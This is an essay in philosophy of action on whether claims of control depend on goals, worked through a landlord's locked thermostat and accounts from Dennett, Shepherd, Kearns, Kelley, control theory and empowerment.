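# Whether being in control depends on an agent's goals

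## What it means to say that someone is in control

In ordinary use, to control something is to be able to bring it into a wanted condition and keep it there. A pilot controls an aircraft, a teacher controls a classroom, and a diabetic controls her blood sugar with insulin. Engineers have a mathematical theory of control, armies and management schools have their own definitions, and philosophers treat control as something an agent must have in order to act intentionally or be responsible. Agreement on what control is has come slowly. Shepherd (2013), in *The contours of control*, observed that theorists tend to describe a particular kind, such as managerial or attentional control, while discussing other topics, and that no general account existed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a similar complaint about the literature on humans losing control to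 artificial intelligence, which in their view seldom establishes what control humans have to lose.

The word "wanted" in the definition above is awkward because it seems to make goals part of control. Saying that the pilot controls the aircraft suggests that it goes where she wants, that she could have sent it elsewhere, and that the passengers may hold her to account if it goes to the wrong place. Would the claim still be true, and would it still matter, if nobody had any goals for the aircraft? Even the engineering theory of control is hard to state without goals. In *Control Theory for Physicists*, Bechhoefer contrasts physicists, who describe systems as they are, with control theorists, who try to make a system "better", and he notes that "better" already implies some kind of active agent. A goal here means any state that an agent or system works to bring about or keep. A desire is one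 kind of goal, and a number in a machine's memory may be another.

### The parts of the claim

A control attribution is a statement that some agent or system controls something. It involves a controller, a target (the thing, process or person controlled), a range of states the target could be in, and, on most accounts, a goal that picks out some of those states. Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, takes the range and the goal from a definition by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a controller has goals about some other thing that can move into various states. Without a range of possible states, there is nothing to control. A hiker may be pleased that a mountain is in Scotland but has no control over where it is, because the mountain can't be moved.

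The example throughout is a landlord who locks the thermostat in a rented flat at 19 °C. The heating keeps the room between 18.5 and 19.5 °C on 95 of 100 winter days. The tenant wants 22 °C. The boiler could maintain that about as well as it maintains 19 °C, so only the lock prevents her from having it.

The target of control has to be named carefully, because the variable people care about can differ from the one a sensor measures, as the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* points out. Someone who sets the thermostat to 68 °F in a living room with a roaring fire may still be cold in the study. The chapter also retells the story of a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap, which kept the reading down while the batch was about to explode.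 The tenant could similarly get a warmer room by draping a cold wet cloth over the thermostat. The device would keep its sensor near 19 °C while the room climbed towards 22, and whether "the temperature" was still under control would depend on which temperature one meant.

### The feedback loop

The household thermostat is the textbook's illustration of feedback, and its loop has four steps. A sensor measures the room temperature. The device compares the reading with the set point, the temperature it works to hold (19 °C in the flat); engineers call the difference the error. If the room is too cold, the device opens the boiler's gas valve. Then the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats. With a simple on-off thermostat, the boiler shuts down when the room is slightly above the set point and relights when it is slightly below, so the flat's temperature moves within a band instead of staying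 perfectly steady.

A loop can also work as designed and still fail. According to the textbook, a furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. A weaker one won't keep the house warm enough that day, however good the sensor is. The five bad days in the flat may have been the five coldest.

Engineers also speak of control when the result is not measured, as with a boiler on a timer. They call this open-loop control. The textbook illustrates the effect of the missing measurement with a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. In its simplified model, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1 per cent of uphill gradient takes off 5. An open-loop controller opens the throttle 6.5 degrees and leaves it there, so a 1 per cent hill slows the car to 60. A feedback controller that opens the throttle by ten times the gap between desired and actual speed cuts the effect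 of the hill by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 mph, but on a level road the car always runs about 0.6 mph below the set speed.

### Causing, influencing and predicting

Many things cause an outcome without controlling it. In an exchange with the philosopher Gregg Caruso, quoted in the blog post *Moral Responsibility* (2022), Dennett objects to the idea that people's pasts control them. A past would have to monitor feedback about a person's behaviour and adjust its interventions, and it can do neither. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) uses remote control and ballistic trajectories to distinguish causing from controlling. He describes a drone pilot as depending on current information about the effects of every joystick push. A gunner causes a cannonball to land where it does, but cannot correct its path after the shot.

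Requiring feedback may be too strict, though. The boiler on a timer gets no feedback, and engineers still call that control. Somebody chose the timer's setting to produce a certain temperature, and a person's past has no such setting. So the case of the past may support requiring a goal as much as it supports requiring feedback.

Causing the result one intended is still not enough for control, because the success may be luck. Shepherd imagines a hopeless batter called Frankie, who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. Frankie's intention caused the swing, which caused the home run, and the result matched his intention perfectly. Yet hardly anyone would say he controlled it. If the pitch had come in an inch higher or a mile per hour faster, he would very probably have missed. Shepherd thinks Frankie lacks the ability to repeat his success when the circumstances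 vary a little.

Influence is weaker still. To influence a target is to make a difference to it, whether or not in a direction that anyone wants. The tenant who opens a window influences the temperature for a few minutes, until the boiler compensates. The room also influences the thermostat every time the sensor takes a reading. *Control*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, describes the relation as asymmetric: the controller may change the state of the controlled system in any way, even destroy it, while the controlled system's action on the controller only forms a perception in the controller.

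A person can predict something without controlling it. By January the tenant can forecast tomorrow's temperature correctly nineteen times in twenty, but this gives her no control over it, even if she likes what she predicts. Chin and colleagues say that a controller's goals must not be a foregone conclusion, and they give the example of the sunrise. People want the sun to come up and it reliably does, but humanity does not control it because it would come up whatever anyone did.

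### Who controls the temperature?

On Chin and colleagues' account, the landlord has the best claim to being in control. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it deploys to reach that goal. In their nearly identical example, someone wants an office building kept within 2 degrees of 20 °C. A human sets that range, and the thermostat does not "set and get" goals of its own. Likewise, the landlord is the entity in the flat, and the thermostat, boiler and radiators make up the system.

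An engineer would readily say that the thermostat controls the temperature. The textbook uses "controller" for the component that computes the signal to the furnace, which in a house is part of the thermostat. Gentry also counts artefacts as controllers, since he reads the "wants" in Dennett's definition as goal states that need not be human ones. In his main example, a sports photographer controls the camera's autofocus by switching it on, and the autofocus controls the lens. TsviBT (2022), writing on the Alignment Forum, calls this pattern transmission, in which X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z. The landlord likewise controls the room's temperature by controlling how the thermostat controls it, so the two answers mostly don't conflict.

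Whether the thermostat is also an agent depends on how broadly the word is defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a very broad sense, in which anything that brings about changes in other things is an agent, from the usual and much narrower sense, which requires intentional action. The thermostat is an agent in the broad sense, but so is a falling brick. The encyclopedia also reports a debate about whether beings simpler than people can have genuine agency without mental representations.

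The tenant is right to say that she has no control over the heating, but she may still have control over other things she cares about. Chin and colleagues hold that control is relative both to who has it and to the level at which they have it, and that someone can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. If the tenant's underlying goal is to be warm, a thick jumper and an electric blanket may leave her in control of that, but they won't help if she wants a room where her guests can take their coats off.

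### Three questions, and whose goals

Goals might matter to control in three ways that are easy to confuse. The truth of a claim such as "the landlord controls the temperature" might depend on somebody's goals. The degree of control might also depend on them, as might the claim's normative force, meaning what it implies about success, reasons for action or what people may demand of one another. A goal-indexed account is one on which a claim that someone is in control, or the claim's normative force, holds only relative to some agent's goals.

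Shepherd measures degree of control as a success rate across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which the agent has a given intention and tries to carry it out. In his example, Bill aims a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. The same throws therefore give him a degree of control of 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on how closely the result must match his intention. The landlord scores about 0.95 for staying within half a degree of 19 °C, and would presumably score less for staying within a tenth of a degree. The 0.95 is only an estimate, because it comes from one winter's record and Shepherd's rate also covers circumstances that never came about. The tenant, trying for 22 °C with a locked dial, scores close to zero.

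Stephen Kearns, a philosopher at Florida State University, distinguishes three scales of control: effectiveness, which is reliability; the fineness of what a controller produces; and extent, which is how many states of affairs the controller controls. A landlord who replaced the fixed setting with a dial running from 10 to 25 °C would gain extent, but the heating would be no better at holding 19 °C. It is much less obvious that extent depends on what the landlord currently wants, because he may never touch the dial.

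A person can say yes to one of these questions and no to another. An engineer may think that nothing counts as control without a set point, so whether something is in control depends on a goal, but deny that this implies anything about what people ought to do. Someone else may regard control as a causal power that exists whether or not anyone wants to use it, and still think that it matters only because of what people want. Gentry notes a related split between a "thin" notion of control, which doesn't bear on moral or legal debates, and a "thick" one, which does, and declines to choose between them.

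Anyone who says that control depends on goals must also say whose goals count. The obvious candidate is the controller, who in the flat is the landlord, with the goal of keeping it at 19 °C. Another is whoever is being controlled. A room has no goals, but the tenant living in it does, and if the landlord keeps it cool to push her out, she is a target of control too. The designer's goals may differ from both, since the manufacturer might have built the thermostat mainly to save gas. The designer's goals matter more with the newer thermostats that the textbook describes, which learn a temperature schedule from when people are at home, so perhaps nobody in the building chose the temperature. The last candidate is the speaker. A neighbour who worries about frozen pipes says that the heating upstairs is under control, while the tenant's doctor, who worries about her chest, says that it isn't.

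Whether something is under control relative to a goal is still a matter of fact. A girl of eight who stands 1.40 m is tall for a child and short for an adult. "Tall" needs a comparison group, but once it has one, the claim can be checked with a tape measure. "Under control, relative to the goal of 19 °C" can be checked in the same way with a thermometer, and the landlord could be sincerely wrong about it. Shepherd borrows a distinction from the philosopher Rae Langton. A property is relational if describing it requires mentioning other things, but it can still belong to its owner intrinsically, even if those other things don't exist. Langton thinks it natural to view causal powers this way, and Shepherd finds it plausible that an agent's control is the same.

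Indexing to the speaker comes closest to making control a matter of opinion, because the same sentence can be true when the neighbour says it and false when the doctor does. But whether it is true still depends on the speaker's goals and the state of the flat, not on what the speaker believes. The problem with the view is that when the landlord says the heating is under control and the tenant says it isn't, they appear to contradict each other, but they don't if each statement is implicitly relative to its speaker's goal.

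## How goals enter definitions of control

Philosophers who define control mostly consider the controller's goals rather than the speaker's. They disagree about whether those goals determine if anyone is in control at all, affect only how much control there is, or only identify which feature of a situation someone controls.

Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) defines control in terms of what the controller wants. In the wording Gentry quotes, A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. Dennett adds that if A wants B to be in a state it could be in, but has no way of putting it there, then "to that extent A does not control B". The landlord meets the definition because he wants the room at 19 °C and can put it there. The tenant wants 22 °C, which is also within the room's normal range, but she has no way of getting it, so to that extent she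 does not control the room. If she wanted 60 °C, failing to get it wouldn't count against her control, because 60 °C is outside the normal range.

Under this definition, wants affect both whether something is a controller and how much control it has. Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, cites Dennett's further remark that a controller's states must include desires, or something like desires, about the states of something else. Each unmet want then reduces the amount of control. It is slightly strange that the tenant could end her frustration, and perhaps gain control, by ceasing to want 22 °C. Whether she would gain control depends on whether "whichever state A wants" covers only the wants A has or also those A might have had.

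Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, thinks engineers and biologists use "control" much as he does. For them, a system has control when they can model its behaviour in terms of goal-states and processes that drive it towards them. He doesn't think this makes every such system an agent, and his own definitions start from the mental states of agents.

### Measuring the match

In Kearns's definition, both whether an agent has control and how much depend on the agent's goals. An agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if the agent's pro-attitudes non-deviantly cause that state and make it probable to degree N. A pro-attitude is wanting, intending or otherwise favouring something, and "non-deviantly" means, roughly, not by a fluke. His example is a man on a tightrope who intends to walk across, does so because he intends to, and was likely to manage it given the intention.

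The definition gives an awkward result for the flat. On 95 days the landlord's wish for 19 °C caused the room to be at 19 °C and made that about 95 per cent probable, so he controlled that state to degree 0.95. On the other five days the room wasn't at 19 °C, so his wish can't have caused it to be. By the definition, he had no control over that state on those days, even though his wish, the boiler and the lock hadn't changed. It seems better to say that he had the same control all winter but still missed 19 °C on five days.

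Shepherd separates having control from exercising it. Having control depends on the agent's success rate across many circumstances. On his 2014 account, exercising control on a particular occasion requires three conditions. The agent's behaviour must approximate the content of an intention to some degree (the match condition). The behaviour must fall within the agent's normal range, which depends on what the agent would do across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances (the range condition). It must also come about by one of the causal routes that normally produce the agent's successes (the route condition).

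Shepherd follows the philosopher Alfred Mele in taking the content of an intention to be a plan, which can include means as well as an end. A basketball player's plan might be to face the basket, find the rim, aim just beyond its front edge, follow through and score. The landlord's might be to set the thermostat, lock it and keep the flat within half a degree of 19 °C. So control requires an intention, since without one there is no plan to match. The intention also affects the degree of control, because a closer match to the plan by the usual route means more control.

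Shepherd's later book allows anything within reach of an agent's causal powers to count as the agent's behaviour, so the room's temperature can count as the landlord's behaviour. It matches his plan on 95 of the 100 days. Whether those days lie within the normal range depends on how the heating would have performed in other circumstances, such as a colder January or with a window left open. If it would mostly have held 19 °C, a day at 19.2 °C is within the normal range. The usual route runs from the sensor through the gas valve to the radiators. If the boiler breaks down in March and sunshine happens to keep the room at 19 °C all afternoon, the temperature matches the plan perfectly, but the landlord isn't exercising control, because the heat came by another route.

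The tenant has no successes over the same 100 days, because the room never comes within half a degree of 22 °C. Shepherd's measure is relative to goals in the sense that the same temperatures give a different result when only the goal changes. His success rate counts only attempts, so a day when the tenant stayed under a blanket and left the dial alone isn't a failure. The days when she did try add no successes either, because the dial won't turn.

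Behaviour can also match an agent's goal without the agent having control. Suppose the tenant will accept any temperature within 3.5 degrees of 22 °C (18.5 to 25.5 °C), so that the room now satisfies her on exactly the same 95 days as it satisfies the landlord. She still has no control, because what she wants makes no difference to the temperature. Shepherd's 2021 version of the definition explicitly excludes her case by also requiring the agent's plan to be among the causes of the behaviour.

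### When a wish comes true by accident

A killing, like Frankie's lucky home run, can happen because someone intended it and still not be under their control. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber intends to khis partner by letting go of the rope. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake, and he loses his grip and drops his partner. The climber got what he intended, but he seems to have lost control of his hands. Philosophers call this deviant causation, in which a mental state causes the outcome it is about, but in the wrong way.

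The accident can also happen later, outside the body. In another of Davidson's cases, a man fires at his victim and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the victim to death.

Kearns deals with such cases by requiring that the goal cause the outcome non-deviantly. Shepherd tried out a definition of this kind and saw that it might be circular. If the only available account of non-deviant causation is that the agent was in control, it defines control as a match brought about in a controlled way. Kearns leaves open what non-deviant causation is.

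Shepherd's remedy is to define having control first, using a success rate, which can be counted without a theory of deviance. We hold the climber's plan fixed, vary the wind, the weight on the rope and how well he slept, and record how often he carries the plan out and by what route. When he succeeds, it will nearly always be because he opened his hand. A tremble might shake the rope loose once, but trembling has a very low success rate as a way of dropping people. It is therefore not among the routes that normally lead to success, so the drop fails the route condition. Killing people by frightening pigs fails it for the same reason.

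More than one philosopher who encountered early versions of Shepherd's account objected to what it implies about lucky successes. Suppose a basketball player called Becky intends to score without touching the rim. In one case, her shot hits the back of the rim, bounces oddly, grazes the top of the backboard and drops in. In the other, the shot is closer to what she intended, but it rattles around the rim and comes out. The objectors think she had more control when she scored. Shepherd disagrees, because that shot went in only through an odd bounce. On this account, the goal sets the standard for judging the shot, but reaching the goal does not in itself mean she had more control.

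He treats random variation in the same way. Suppose a player who makes half his free throws makes one and misses the next, and nothing relevant differs in how the two came about. The difference in outcome is noise, and the player exercised the same control both times. Now suppose random variation in the heating leaves the room at 19.5 °C on one morning and 19.6 °C on another just as cold, and only the first temperature is within the landlord's tolerance. The landlord controlled the temperature no better on the first morning.

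The remedy depends on reliability, so accidents that happen reliably are a problem for it. Shepherd considers an angel balanced on the head of a pin. The angel's intentions cause completely random movements, but when it intends to fall, it succeeds every time because any movement will tip it off. Shepherd accepts that these falls aren't deviant, reasoning that success is sometimes easy.

Kelley makes a similar concession about Davidson's climber. She holds that he controls the drop to some small degree, because he aimed at it and it wasn't a fluke, since he would have lost his nerve in a range of similar situations. He didn't control when it happened, because he hadn't intended to let go at that moment. For readers who find this hard to accept, Kelley offers a weaker version on which the right sort of facts about the climber's mind and body must explain the drop, though someone would still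 have to specify which facts those are.

The concession is easier to accept if we specify what the climber controls. If his hands shook whenever he thought of murder, he would have no control over how they moved. He might still have some control over whether his partner fell, and he could even learn to exploit the shaking.

### Separating the goal from the plan

In the 2021 book, Shepherd replaces intentions with a wider class called plan-states, which may include desires and urges. A plan-state must set out a goal, help move the agent towards it, and belong to the agent rather than to a subsystem such as early vision. He takes his model of a plan from the philosopher Myles Brand, who treated it as an ordered triple ⟨A, h, g⟩. A is a set of types of action, h orders them by how they depend on one another, and g specifies which results are the goals.

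Brand included the goal, g, because people can follow the same recipe with different goals. One baker follows the steps to get a cake, while another follows them to test the recipe. In Shepherd's variation, one person wants the butter and cocoa to blend just right, and the other wants something for the dog's birthday. They may produce very similar cakes, yet one has largely failed and the other has done very well.

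A person can also carry out the steps of a plan perfectly and still miss the goal. Shepherd's young son planned to snatch a cherry sweet from his father's hand and shove it into his mouth. He did so, but the sweet was cola-flavoured. He had plenty of control with respect to snatching the sweet but, as it turned out, none with respect to getting a cherry one.

Separating the two lets Shepherd compare people whose plans differ. Bill is a professional darts player and Torrey an amateur, and both are aiming for a triple-twenty. Bill's plan is probably much more detailed, covering his stance, his grip and where he directs his attention. If each man's throws count only against his own plan, there is no common standard, and Torrey might match his cruder plan rather well. So Shepherd also defines control with respect to a goal. An agent's degree of control over goal G in circumstances C is

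(circumstances in C in which the agent achieves G) ÷ (all the circumstances in C),

where C is well chosen and a plan that includes G helps to cause the agent's behaviour in every case. On this measure, knowing more ways to reach a goal adds to one's control over it. A tenant who knows the trick with the wet cloth has more control with respect to 22 °C than one who doesn't, behind the same locked dial.

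The number still depends on which circumstances go into C. Shepherd imagines an agent who scores 0.8 on one reasonable set, 0.7 on another and 0.26 on a third. He declines to merge these into one true figure because that can hide why they differ. Whether a set is reasonable depends partly on the agent and partly on what the person measuring control wants to find out, so the measure reflects that person's purposes as well as the controller's goal. For example, a landlord who wants to know whether the pipes will freeze should look at the coldest nights, which hardly matter to someone estimating the annual gas bill.

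They matter less to whether somebody exercised control on a particular occasion, because Shepherd then starts from the actual situation. If a man is both anxious and well rested, one can't judge his performance against a set of circumstances that includes his anxiety but not the fact that he is well rested.

An agent's other goals can also reduce control. In Shepherd's 2014 paper, Jim intends to lose 15 pounds in a month but keeps giving in to his fondness for imperial stout and loses only 7. His wife Kim, who has the same fondness, intends to lose 10 pounds, manages the desire and loses all 10. Shepherd thinks strength of desire matters but doesn't fully explain failures of control. His example is Nic, a nervous basketball player who makes 91 per cent of his free throws but misses the one that would have saved the game. Nic badly wanted to score but lacked the ability to calm down. Shepherd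 therefore measures control separately in circumstances with interfering motives ("hot" control) and without them ("cold" control). A landlord who wants 19 °C but dislikes paying for gas may have excellent cold control of the heating but less hot control.

### If the goal had been different

Shepherd keeps the plan fixed and asks how often it would succeed. The philosopher John Bishop instead varied the intention. He held that an agent exercises control only if the behaviour would have changed to match each of a wide enough range of other intentions. Suppose the landlord's thermostat has jammed at 19 °C, which is where he wants it. It keeps the flat at 19 °C in all weathers but couldn't hold 20 °C if he asked for it. By Bishop's test, he isn't exercising control. Shepherd thinks someone in this position can be, with respect to the plan he has, though he would lose that control if he wanted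 a different temperature.

A dice game makes Bishop's test look attractive. Mike will win $20 unless he throws a double six. He wants to win, throws a seven and wins. Mele and Paul Moser deny that Mike has the control over the dice that he would need to avoid a double six intentionally. Shepherd puts Mike's chance of winning near 92 per cent, though with fair dice it is 35 in 36, or about 97 per cent. Either way, Mike is at least as reliable as the best free-throw shooters. Shepherd admits that it sounds odd to credit Mike with control but sees no principled reason to refuse. Even an excellent shooter who has done everything he can might still miss.

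Bishop's test suggests that control also depends on what the agent would have achieved with a different goal. If Mike had wanted a double six, he would have thrown the dice in much the same way and got one about once in 36 tries. But a good shooter who decided to hit the backboard could usually do it.

Kelley finds room for both ideas. Her theory is that an action is a movement the mover controls, where "movement" covers any change in an individual's mental or physical properties. Applying it to the temperature of a room stretches it a little. One individual controls another's movement, or its own, when three conditions hold:

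- The aim condition requires the controller to represent the movement "in a positive or to-be-realized manner" while it is happening.
- The modal condition requires that the success be no accident.
- The explanatory condition requires that the aim help to explain the non-accidental success, and that the rest of the explanation lie either in the controller's own mind and body or in outside things that the controller is using as means.

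On the modal condition, Kelley describes two basketball players. One can make a free throw when she is tired, when it is cold, indoors or outdoors. The other can choose whether the ball drops in cleanly, bounces in off the front of the rim or comes in off the backboard, but only in very precise conditions. Kelley says both have significant control, but of different kinds. The jammed thermostat gives the landlord the first kind. A thermostat with a working dial and a weak boiler, which could hold any setting he chose on a mild day but none on a cold one, would give him the second. The case for Bishop's test is therefore best read as showing that the two kinds of control should be measured separately, and that Mike has a great deal of one and almost none of the other.

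Kelley's explanatory condition deals with cases where someone else brings about what you want. You intend to kick your leg, and a doctor who can read minds obliges by tapping your knee with a hammer. He is skilled and would have succeeded whatever got in his way. You aimed at the kick, it was no accident, and your aim helps to explain it, but the doctor controlled it and you didn't. Kelley thinks you would both have controlled the kick if you had known about him and formed the intention so that he would tap your knee. Similarly, if the landlord overheard the tenant complaining and turned the heating up to 22 °C out of kindness, the tenant would not have controlled the heating. If she complained because she knew he was listening, she would have had some control over it.

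Kelley's definition depends on the goal in more ways than any of the others. The goal determines whether the agent has control and what it controls, because an agent controls something only under the description it aims at. For example, a person may control an arm movement as "raising my arm" but not as "knocking over a cup". The goal also affects the degree of control, which depends on how much of a detailed aim the agent achieves and how much the result would have changed if the aim had been different.

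It therefore matters whose goal it is, but Kelley's and Shepherd's definitions are both incomplete on this point. Kelley leaves for further work what makes a goal someone's own. She finds it unclear, for example, whether a heating system has goals of its own or only those of the person who built it. Shepherd relies on an intuitive grasp of which states are the agent's.

### Side effects that the agent sees coming

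In an example from Gilbert Harman, a sniper fires at a soldier even though he knows the shot will also alert the enemy, which he doesn't want. Philosophers usually use the example to ask whether he alerts the enemy intentionally, but it is also a problem for any definition that ties control to goals. Whether the enemy finds out is surely up to the sniper, since he could choose not to fire, yet alerting them is not part of his goal.

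Shepherd writes that events which the agent doesn't represent as contributing to the plan are not under the agent's control. On a plain reading, a sniper who shoots a soldier controls whether the soldier dies but not whether the enemy hears about it. That is hard to believe, and it looks like an excuse that a factory owner could also use to deny control over whether the factory pollutes a river.

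Kelley avoids this result by counting foreseen side effects as aims. If a pilot intends to bomb an ammunition plant and expects civilians to die, she thinks that, in a clear sense, the pilot sees the deaths as something to be brought about. This gets the pilot's responsibility right but uses the word "aim" very broadly. Kelley introduced aims to explain why control involves success by the agent's own standards. But if the civilians had left the day before, nothing would have gone wrong by the pilot's standards, and the pilot might have been relieved. If expecting a result is enough for aiming at it, the aim condition becomes largely a condition about knowledge.

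Read literally, Kearns's definition also counts the side effect as controlled, but for a different reason. The sniper's wish to kill the soldier causes the shot that alerts the enemy, and makes it nearly certain that they will be alerted. This gives him a high degree of control over alerting them, because the definition requires only that his pro-attitudes cause the state, not that they be about it. Kearns may not intend this, since the tightrope walker in his example does intend to cross. On the literal reading, an agent needs some goal to have control, but can control things that none of their goals are about.

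The best reply for someone who wants to keep goals in the definition uses Shepherd's distinction between having control and exercising it. He would say that the sniper knowingly caused the alert, and that people can be blamed for what they knowingly cause as well as for what they do intentionally. He adds that an agent who can knowingly cause something can also do it intentionally. A sniper who knows that a shot will alert the enemy can make alerting them part of his plan.

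Under Shepherd's definition, an agent has voluntary control over a result if they would bring it about often enough when planning to, provided that nothing prevents them from forming such a plan and nobody forces it on them. (The last proviso excludes a person who hands over money at gunpoint.) The agent need never adopt the plan. The sniper therefore has control over whether he alerts the enemy, even though he doesn't exercise that control in pursuit of any goal when he fires.

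This seems right about the sniper, and it doesn't require Kelley's pilot to have what he dreads as a goal. But it counts against the view that control depends on the goals people actually have, because the sniper's control over the alert depends on a goal he never had. The landlord is in the same position if his boiler bangs every time it relights and wakes the neighbour downstairs. Waking her serves no goal of his, but he knows about the noise and could have the boiler serviced, so he can hardly claim that it is out of his control.

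## Accounts of control that leave out the agent's actual goals

A sniper can control whether the enemy is alerted, and a landlord can control whether his boiler wakes the neighbour, even though neither wants that to happen. One way to explain this is to define control by the difference an agent can make, without mentioning goals. A less drastic way is to keep goals in the definition but include those the agent might have had as well as those it has.

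### With the act and without it

The simplest measure of making a difference subtracts one probability from another:

ΔP = P(outcome | act) − P(outcome | no act)

Suppose the flat would be within half a degree of 19 °C on 3 winter days in 100 with the heating off, and on 95 with the thermostat set and locked. When the landlord sets the thermostat, ΔP is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. When the tenant pushes at the locked dial, ΔP is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Neither calculation depends on whether the landlord or the tenant wants 19 °C. Similarly, ΔP between the sniper firing and alerting the enemy is close to 1, however much he regrets it.

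Psychologists compare ΔP with people's own estimates of how much control they have. Political scientists have used the same two probabilities to define power over people. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) discusses a definition that compares how likely B is to do something if A performs a certain act with how likely B is to do it if A doesn't.

ΔP also avoids the odd result that Shepherd's success rate gave for Mike and his dice. Mike's chance of avoiding a double six is the same whether he tries to avoid one or throws without caring, so ΔP is zero. ΔP is large for a good basketball player, who is far more likely to score when trying to than when throwing the ball without caring where it goes.

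The probabilities in this measure have to describe what would happen if the tenant baked or didn't, with everything else left as it was. If she bakes on Sundays, and the landlord happens to turn the heating up on Sundays, the room is more likely to reach 22 °C when she bakes, even if her baking doesn't warm it. The measure also requires a choice about what counts as "no act". Setting the dial to 19 °C makes a large difference compared with leaving the heating off, but almost none compared with setting it to 19.1 °C.

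### Reaching every state

Engineers call a system controllable if some choice of inputs could take it from any state to any other in a finite time. There is a standard test for a system that obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x lists the n quantities that describe its state and u is the input. The system is controllable exactly when n of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B are independent, meaning that none of those n columns is a combination of the others.

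Suppose two identical rooms lose heat to the outside and exchange heat through a shared wall, and only one has a radiator. If x lists how much warmer each room is than the outdoor air, then B is (1, 0) and AB is (−a, b), where a is the rate at which a room loses heat and b is the rate at which heat crosses the wall. These columns are independent as long as b isn't zero, so a single valve is enough to control both temperatures. If both rooms instead have equal radiators run off one valve, B becomes (1, 1) and AB becomes (b − a, b − a). AB is then a multiple of B, so the test fails. The valve heats both rooms equally, so it can't make one warmer than the other.

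Controllability, by this test, is a property of the heating and the rooms, so it doesn't depend on anyone's goals or on whether the landlord or the tenant has the key to the lock. It also doesn't quite match the everyday idea of control as bringing something into a condition and keeping it there. The test assumes that the input can be arbitrarily large or negative, so the radiator would have to be able to cool the room as well as heat it. The test also covers only reaching a state, not staying in it. In the first arrangement, the valve can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures for a moment, but it can hold only those pairs in which the unheated room's difference from the outdoor temperature is a fixed fraction of the heated room's.

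A logic by van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2014), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, does include the people. It describes a situation with variables that are either true or false, and gives each variable to exactly one agent, who may set it as he or she likes. A group C controls a statement φ when

controls(C, φ) = ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ,

where ◇φ means that C could make φ true by resetting its own variables while everything else stays as it is. So an agent must be able to make the statement true and also be able to make it false. Nobody controls whether the dial is either at 19 °C or not at 19 °C, because nobody can make that false. Chin and colleagues' point about the sunrise comes out the same way.

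Control in this logic can depend on luck. Suppose the landlord owns the variable "the dial is at 19 °C" and the gas company owns "the gas is on". While the gas is on, the landlord controls the statement "the dial is at 19 °C and the gas is on", because he can make it true or false with the dial alone. He doesn't control the second half, however, and if the gas company cuts the supply, he loses control of the whole statement.

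The logic was built to describe handing control over. When the landlord gives the tenant the key, she gains control of the dial, but the transfer itself doesn't change the temperature, so a record of temperatures alone wouldn't show it. Van der Hoek and colleagues also define second-order control, which is control over who controls what. The landlord has second-order control over the dial because he can hand over the key or keep it. They point out that human societies often separate the two kinds of control, letting someone make a choice but not pass it on to somebody else. For example, a tenant with the key might be forbidden to lend it to her lodger.

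### Empowerment

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure in 2005 that gives control in amounts. They called it empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to what its sensors register later:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits that S reveals about A. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is zero if the actions do nothing, and log₂ N bits if they can reliably produce N results that the sensor can tell apart.

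Suppose the landlord's dial has eleven reliable settings: off, and every whole degree from 16 to 25 °C. Whoever can turn it has log₂ 11, or about 3.46 bits. The tenant with the locked dial has log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If the thermostat jams so that the landlord can choose only off or 19 °C, he has 1 bit.

The measure uses the maximum information an agent could send because the amount it actually sends can understate its control. A landlord who always leaves the dial at 19 °C, even though he could turn it, sends no information because his choice never varies. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) therefore disregard what the agent actually does. They suggest imagining that someone has removed the agent's controller and is studying the "empty shell" that remains. They wanted a quantity that would be useful to an organism whatever it was trying to do. In their view, a bacterium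 near sugar, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money in the bank are all better off because they have more options.

The tenant's empowerment is zero if we consider only the dial. If she can also open the window, she can change the temperature five minutes from now, so she has some empowerment over that horizon. Over two hours she has hardly any, because the boiler will have compensated. Klyubin and colleagues include the horizon in the measure by fixing the number of steps between the actions and the sensor reading.

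### Getting what one wants without controlling it

A tenant who happens to like the temperature her landlord has chosen still doesn't control it, and both measures correctly reflect this. Even if she wants the landlord's setting of 19 °C, her empowerment is zero, and so is ΔP for anything she does with the dial.

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck on similar grounds. *Power and Luck* (2012), an article on Steven Lukes's website, quotes him as defining power as a person's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been "in the direction he desires". How often people get what they desire also depends on what would have happened without them. The contented tenant's room would have been at 19 °C on 95 days whatever she did, so all 95 are luck. Unlike ΔP or empowerment, Barry's definition mentions desire, but only to give power a direction, and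 it still requires the person to make a difference.

The results from Shepherd's account and empowerment match for the tenant but differ for the landlord whose thermostat has jammed at the setting he wants. The landlord's success rate is as high as ever, but his empowerment is 1 bit, compared with 3.46 bits for a landlord with a working dial. The results differ because the success rate measures how well he does what he is trying to do, while empowerment measures how much else he could have done.

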